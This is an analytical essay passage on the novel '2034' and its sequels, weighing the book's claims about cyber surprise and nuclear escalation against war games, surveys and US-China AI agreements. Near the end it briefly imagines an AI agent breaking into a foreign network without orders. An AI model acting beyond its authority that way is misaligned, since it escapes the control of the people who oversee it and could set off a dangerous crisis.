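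The other way involves nuclear command and control directly. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described it in a 2018 article on "entanglement", his term for nuclear and conventional forces depending on the same equipment. For example, the American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also spot conventional missiles and help defences shoot them down. China might disable those satellites just to get its conventional missiles through to an airbase. This would look to Washington like the start of a nuclear attack. In a 2020 article, Acton added that hacking adds to the confusion, because a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear networks may be unable to tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to sabotage.

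Stavridis relies on the first of these. In the GZERO interview he came close to the second, saying that China can go after command and control in a way the Soviets never could, but he concluded that the Navy needs sextants and old aircraft. Woodson thinks this is the novel's biggest hole. He believes any American government since the 1960s would have taken the loss of communications with its nuclear forces as a first strike and retaliated massively. That retaliation is doubtful, because the United States keeps missile submarines and airborne command posts so that a president who loses contact does not have to fire at once. But the Pentagon said in its 2018 nuclear policy that America might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

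When the president in "2034" orders the strike on Zhanjiang, she knows that her fleet is gone and that Taiwan is next, so neither route quite describes her decision. She has been beaten, and better communications would not have changed that. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, would class this as deliberate escalation, in which a government uses nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. She distinguishes it from accidents and from inadvertent escalation, in which a conventional war unintentionally threatens nuclear forces. Surprise therefore matters to the plot mainly because it causes the defeat, and the misjudgement that Stavridis warns about contributes less to the escalation than he suggests.

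Schneider makes two points that complicate his remedies. She argues that the most dangerous cyberattacks corrupt data people trust, which implies that a screen showing false information is more worrying than one that goes blank. And separating nuclear networks from conventional ones, the obvious remedy for entanglement, lets attackers be surer that they are hitting the nuclear network, which makes a deliberate first strike more tempting.

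### What war games and surveys have found

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested whether fear of cyberattack pushes people towards nuclear weapons. They ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival, in one milder crisis and one more severe. They randomly gave teams a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system, a weakness in their own, both, or neither. Schneider told The Record that she usually puts four to six people in a group and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister.

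Teams that knew of a weakness in their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them, though some handed launch authority to lower commanders or relied on automatic launch, which makes an accident more likely. Teams that had a way into the rival's system behaved most dangerously. They grew overconfident, put nuclear forces on alert and attacked the rival's nuclear arsenal more aggressively. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay warns of a related "rational miscalculation". A state that has secretly sabotaged its enemy's nuclear command has reason to stand firm, but the enemy doesn't know about the sabotage and stands firm too.

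This fits poorly with Stavridis's argument, because the danger he describes comes from being blinded and the games found more of it among the players doing the blinding. It doesn't refute him, though, because the players only learned of a weakness from a briefing. No game can reproduce how watching 37 ships go down would affect a president.

The survey evidence is similar. In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did similar damage by different means. People were much less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. The researchers call this a "firebreak", after the gap that stops a fire from spreading. In "2034", however, the hacking accompanies a torpedo attack, so the public has sunken ships to be angry about and the firebreak does little to prevent escalation.

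The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run two sets of war games on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first, published in 2023, excluded nuclear weapons and was played 24 times. In most runs China failed to take the island, and the United States typically lost two carriers, the same number as in the novel. The second, run with MIT researchers and published in 2024, allowed nuclear weapons and was played 15 times. The pressure to use them was greatest when a Chinese team's invasion was failing so badly that it threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. The researchers concluded that giving China a way out without humiliation mattered more than nuclear threats.

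These games support Stavridis's point that the outmatched side is more likely to escalate. They also suggest that he may be wrong about which side that would be, although a game in which America loses as badly as it does in the novel might put the pressure to escalate on Washington.

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. China has about 620 warheads and relies on enough of them surviving an attack to retaliate. Its military researchers worry that artificial intelligence will help American forces find and destroy the missiles first. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

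Such studies are not government policy, and military researchers everywhere have reasons to describe the enemy as formidable. But if China's leaders share the fear, they could mistake an American cyberattack on Chinese radars, meant only to protect ships in a naval battle, for the start of a hunt for their missiles. This is the problem Acton describes with the roles reversed, and nothing like it happens in "2034".

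### How likely is "almost inevitably"?

Stavridis told Tufts Now that without early action to prevent it, the ladder of escalation "moves you almost inevitably" towards tactical nuclear use. In the same interview he said that conflicts are not inevitable and that more are avoided than fought. The two statements are compatible if he means that escalation is hard to stop once it has begun. The percentages below are invented to show how strong a claim "almost inevitably" is. Each is the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have happened, starting from a clash in which ships sink.

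| Step | Moderate guess | Gloomy guess |
|---|---|---|
| The clash grows into a battle between fleets | 50% | 80% |
| One side faces a defeat its leaders feel they cannot accept | 50% | 80% |
| Diplomacy fails to stop the fighting in time | 60% | 80% |
| The losing side uses a tactical nuclear weapon | 30% | 80% |
| All four steps | 4.5% | 41% |

Even the pessimistic guesses give a probability of nuclear war below 50 per cent. For the full escalation to be 95 per cent likely, each step would have to be almost 99 per cent likely. Stavridis could fairly object that he was assuming nobody acts to prevent it. If diplomacy is certain to fail, the totals rise to 7.5 and 51 per cent, but war is still far from inevitable.

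This kind of calculation can make an event look too unlikely, because splitting the path to it into more steps tends to lower the estimate. It also covers only one path. Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, argues that new technology could let a crisis jump from low-level conflict to the strategic level without passing through the stages between. However, two past conflicts give some support to lower estimates. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, where hundreds died on each side. All four countries had nuclear weapons and none used them, although neither conflict involved the loss of a fleet.

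A novel makes escalation to nuclear war seem more likely than it would if you calculated the odds, probably because of what Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible, because whenever both happen, that one happens too. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47 per cent against 0.14). The invasion made the break easier to believe by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

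"2034" affects its readers in the same way. The trawler, the captured pilot and the president's fear of looking weak each make the next step more convincing but the exact story less probable. Stavridis can answer that he asked readers to believe only that some path leads from a clash at sea to the use of a nuclear weapon, not that events will follow this exact one. Even a one-in-twenty chance that the next serious naval clash ends that way would be enough to justify alarm.

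## Artificial intelligence and the agreements Stavridis wants

While promoting "2034" in 2021, Stavridis listed artificial intelligence among the technologies in which China was catching up. By 2024, in Audible's *The Man Who Led NATO is Trying to Frighten You*, he was comparing the competition over AI to the wartime race for the atomic bomb and saying that America had to win it. He worries most about America losing just as quantum computers arrive, which he said would leave its systems "completely vulnerable".

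### What quantum computing would break

Much encryption relies on arithmetic that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but with any known method, ordinary computers would need longer than the age of the universe to recover the primes from the product. Banks, websites and armed forces use this difficulty, or similar ones, to agree on secret keys and to prove that a message or software update is genuine.

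In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a shortcut for factoring numbers on a quantum computer by searching for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern is four steps long. Raising 2 to half that length, or 2 squared, gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need slightly more arithmetic at the end. The pattern for a 600-digit number is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can process a vast number of powers in combination and make them interfere, as waves do, until the length of the pattern stands out.

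An enemy with such a machine could read intercepted messages. It could also forge the signature on a software update, and so spread malicious code as the SolarWinds hackers did, but without first breaking into the software company. But "completely vulnerable" is too strong. Encryption in which both sides already share a long secret key would remain secure, and in 2024 the American standards agency published replacements for the methods at risk. The danger is greatest for secrets that spies record now to decode later, and for organisations that are slow to switch, which may well include a navy whose ships serve for decades. Most hackers get in through software flaws and stolen passwords, which better encryption does little to prevent.

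### What AI already does for attackers

DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, reports that researchers have found AI being used to identify such security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. This weakens one of the best reasons to doubt the plot of "2034", Maschmeyer's argument that damaging attacks take a long time to prepare. AI does less to help attackers control their attacks, because software that acts quickly by itself is also harder to restrain.

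Defenders can use the same tools. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions the use of AI in cybersecurity for nuclear command and control as one area where the Pentagon is making progress. But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to install the repair, which takes time on a ship at sea or in a power station that cannot easily shut down.

AI could also change how much armed forces depend on networks. In GZERO Media's *The future of war*, Stavridis predicts a "new triad" of unmanned systems, AI and cyber special forces, with armies paying less attention to personnel and artillery. Drones that need a pilot's signal would make a force easier to blind, but those with enough AI on board can finish an attack after jamming cuts the signal, so AI may partly reduce the dependence on networks that worries him.

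### AI in "2054" and "2084"

In "2054" AI causes a surprise inside the United States. An American president collapses during a speech, killed by what Ackerman calls "a piece of technology" in Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024). Americans are blind even to whether anyone attacked. Some believe the president was murdered and others that the death was natural, and the dispute takes the country to the edge of civil war.

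A race to the "singularity" underlies the plot. Stavridis uses the word to mean the merging of human bodies with technology, though it often refers to the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Ackerman called the race zero-sum, with a vast advantage for whoever gets there first. Stavridis sounded calmer. He compared AI to the printing press, which did harm and a great deal of good, and said people have to steer AI as best they can.

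The war in the third novel is only partly "orchestrated by A.I.", the phrase used in the show notes to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Admiral Stavridis on NATO and the World of 2084*. According to Zacks, in *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, an AI called Beginner's Mind, run from India, draws up the war plans of one side, the Reparationists. Their commander, Joko, improves its plan for a feint because he understands how the enemy will read it, and a tip from a human source sets off events in the final battle that the AI could not predict. Zacks, a former CIA officer, was pleased by this. But the novelists chose to give people this role, and they may well underrate what AI will be able to do by 2084. The two books add more to Stavridis's case about surprise than to the one about nuclear escalation.

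### Is China winning the race?

Stavridis told Gardels in 2021 that America had a slight edge in AI, quantum computing and offensive cyber technology. He saw a "strong possibility" that in ten to fifteen years China would be ahead in all three.

AI development has not followed the forecast so far. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Chinese developers are short of computing power, partly because American export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy. That shortage counts against Stavridis's 2024 explanation that the American lead was shrinking because China was "throwing many more resources at the problem".

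A lead of some months in AI may not matter much in cyberwar. Hackers don't need the best model, only one good enough to find a way in, and China keeps the access Volt Typhoon already gained however good American models become. So Stavridis's view of cyber vulnerability could be right even if his view of AI is wrong.

### Can threats deter a cyberattack?

Stavridis told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that America would never be able to defend all its connected devices and therefore needed cyber deterrence modeled on nuclear deterrence. He said China should know that shutting down the power grid would lead to a series of responses. He told Gardels that an attack on undersea cables should "prompt a similar response".

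Stavridis wants rules as well as threats. In NTI's *Admiral Stavridis on his latest book, 2034*, he recommended that the United States agree on a position with the Europeans, then open talks with Russia and China on limiting offensive cyber weapons. Washington had avoided such talks, presumably because it was ahead, and he thought it should have started them five years earlier. He considered them urgent because the effects of cyberattacks, particularly once quantum computers arrive, will "approach the impact level of nuclear detonations".

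The nuclear model is hard to apply to cyberattacks because the attacker can be difficult to identify. A missile can be tracked from its launch site, but Volt Typhoon hides behind other people's routers. Hackers also plant false clues. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, but American officials were blaming Russia within weeks, and in 2020 prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers. That case suggests that investigators often do find the culprit, and an attacker who expects to be found may hold back. The attacker is also obvious when a cyberattack accompanies torpedoes, as in "2034". Identification is hardest when a blackout occurs during a tense week with no shots fired and the president wants an answer by morning.

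Deterrence also requires showing what you can do. A country can parade a missile without making it less useful, but a cyber weapon usually exploits a flaw that the victim doesn't know about, and revealing the weapon lets the victim fix the flaw. In 2010, researchers exposed Stuxnet, a program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Microsoft then fixed the flaws it had used. A state can get around this problem by building a reputation for skill without revealing any particular weapon, or by threatening a different response, such as sanctions or air strikes.

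Choosing a proportionate response is harder. The United States answered NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. Retaliating for Volt Typhoon would punish China for access it has not used, and American agencies seek the same kind of access. Severe threats are also less believable because the public is reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack, as Kreps and Schneider found in their survey. Even the "similar response" to cable-cutting has a problem, because cables that reach China also serve Japan and Taiwan, and American companies partly own some of them.

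Supporters of deterrence can reply that it works where it matters most, since no state is known to have blacked out an American city. They may be right, or nobody may have had both the ability and a reason to try. The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in a 2017 article in *International Security* that good defences also deter attacks, because they make an attack less likely to be worthwhile. Stavridis presents deterrence as the fallback when defence fails, but the hardening he recommends elsewhere would also help to deter attacks.

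Limits on cyber weapons would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can't count programs the way they count warheads on a missile, because anyone can copy a program in a second, and a government that showed inspectors its hacking tools would give away how they work. A ban on attacking certain targets would be easier to verify, because people notice when the power goes out. In 2015 government experts from twenty countries, including America, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations to a rule of this kind, that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Russian hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine later that year. The rule was voluntary, and Stavridis could fairly argue that it therefore needs a threat behind it.

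### A Cyber Force

Stavridis wants a Cyber Force, a separate military service like the Army or the Navy, so that the US has more people who can carry out such a threat. He told the Carnegie Council that one would exist by 2034 and compared it to the Air Force, which the older services resisted until after the Second World War. Each service now trains its own cyber specialists and lends them to Cyber Command, which runs operations. Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, complain that people too often treat the proposal as a judgment of Cyber Command's performance. The new service would recruit and train specialists, and Cyber Command would still run operations.

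A proposal to create a Cyber Force narrowly failed in a Senate committee in June 2026. The amendment, by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would have placed the new service under the Army (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). A think-tank report that month estimated that creating the service would cost $10 billion and take a year or more (Stassis, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*). More specialists would make retaliation easier to carry out, but leaders would still have to decide whom to hit and how hard.

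### Does retaliation add a rung to the ladder?

A promise to answer every serious cyberattack seems to guarantee the second move in the escalation that Stavridis fears, unless the threat deters the attack. If an attack comes anyway, Washington must either strike back or admit that it was bluffing. If it strikes back, China faces the same choice.

His novel "2034", however, suggests that a limited cyber option might keep a leader from escalating further. The president in the novel cannot answer with a cyberattack, and she authorises the use of a nuclear weapon. A working cyber option would have given her something less terrible to try.

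This depends heavily on the target. Shutting down a port's computers would be less dangerous than attacking military radars, which China could mistake for a hunt for its nuclear missiles. The war games run by Schneider and colleagues also suggest that access to an enemy's nuclear command system makes leaders reckless. A sensible policy would therefore rule out retaliation against nuclear command and control and anything that shares equipment with it. With that limit, the case for having a cyber response ready seems stronger than the case against.

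### Racing and cooperating at once

In the 2026 Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library interview, Stavridis said that people need to get control "pretty damn fast" of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. He added that working with China on this would be a really good idea. Two years earlier, he had called AI a race that America had to win.

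The two positions can be compatible. During the Cold War the superpowers kept building missiles while they set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, both in 1963. But if the race is as zero-sum as Ackerman thinks, the side that is behind has good reason to cheat on any agreement or sabotage its rival. Stavridis's own comparison with the race for the atomic bomb suggests that winning brings a smaller advantage. America won that race in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and America had to negotiate despite its head start.

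AI agents also give both governments a selfish reason to talk. If an agent broke into a foreign network without orders, the victim would probably think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call might be the only way to explain that it wasn't.

### Agreements in 2026

Traditional arms control has weakened. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In 2021 Stavridis hoped to work with Russia to bring China into future negotiations. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three nuclear rivals. China says it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires and will never use nuclear weapons first, but Liang (2026) reports an American intelligence claim that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.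 China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so a cap at present levels would lock in that disadvantage. New START also never covered tactical nuclear weapons, which Stavridis expects a losing side to use first.

Agreements on AI have gone further. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This is close to what Stavridis has been asking for.

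President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 commitment and much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work.

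The 2024 commitment is also incomplete. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries can still put AI into the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders. A person can also be "involved" without having much say. If the Chinese researchers who expect America to cut its nuclear decision time to 90 seconds are right, an officer would have little time to check a computer's warning before approving it.

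Researchers have proposed more specific measures. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavskikh, 2025) calls for red lines on how much AI, and what kinds, countries may put into nuclear and related systems. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) proposes that nuclear powers start by telling one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising. That would be an easy first step because no country would have to give anything up.

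Perry World House argues that an agreement on AI could last even though the technology changes quickly, because armed forces absorb it much more slowly. Scharre and Depp report that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Limits will probably be easier to agree on now than after both militaries have built AI into their nuclear systems and come to rely on it.
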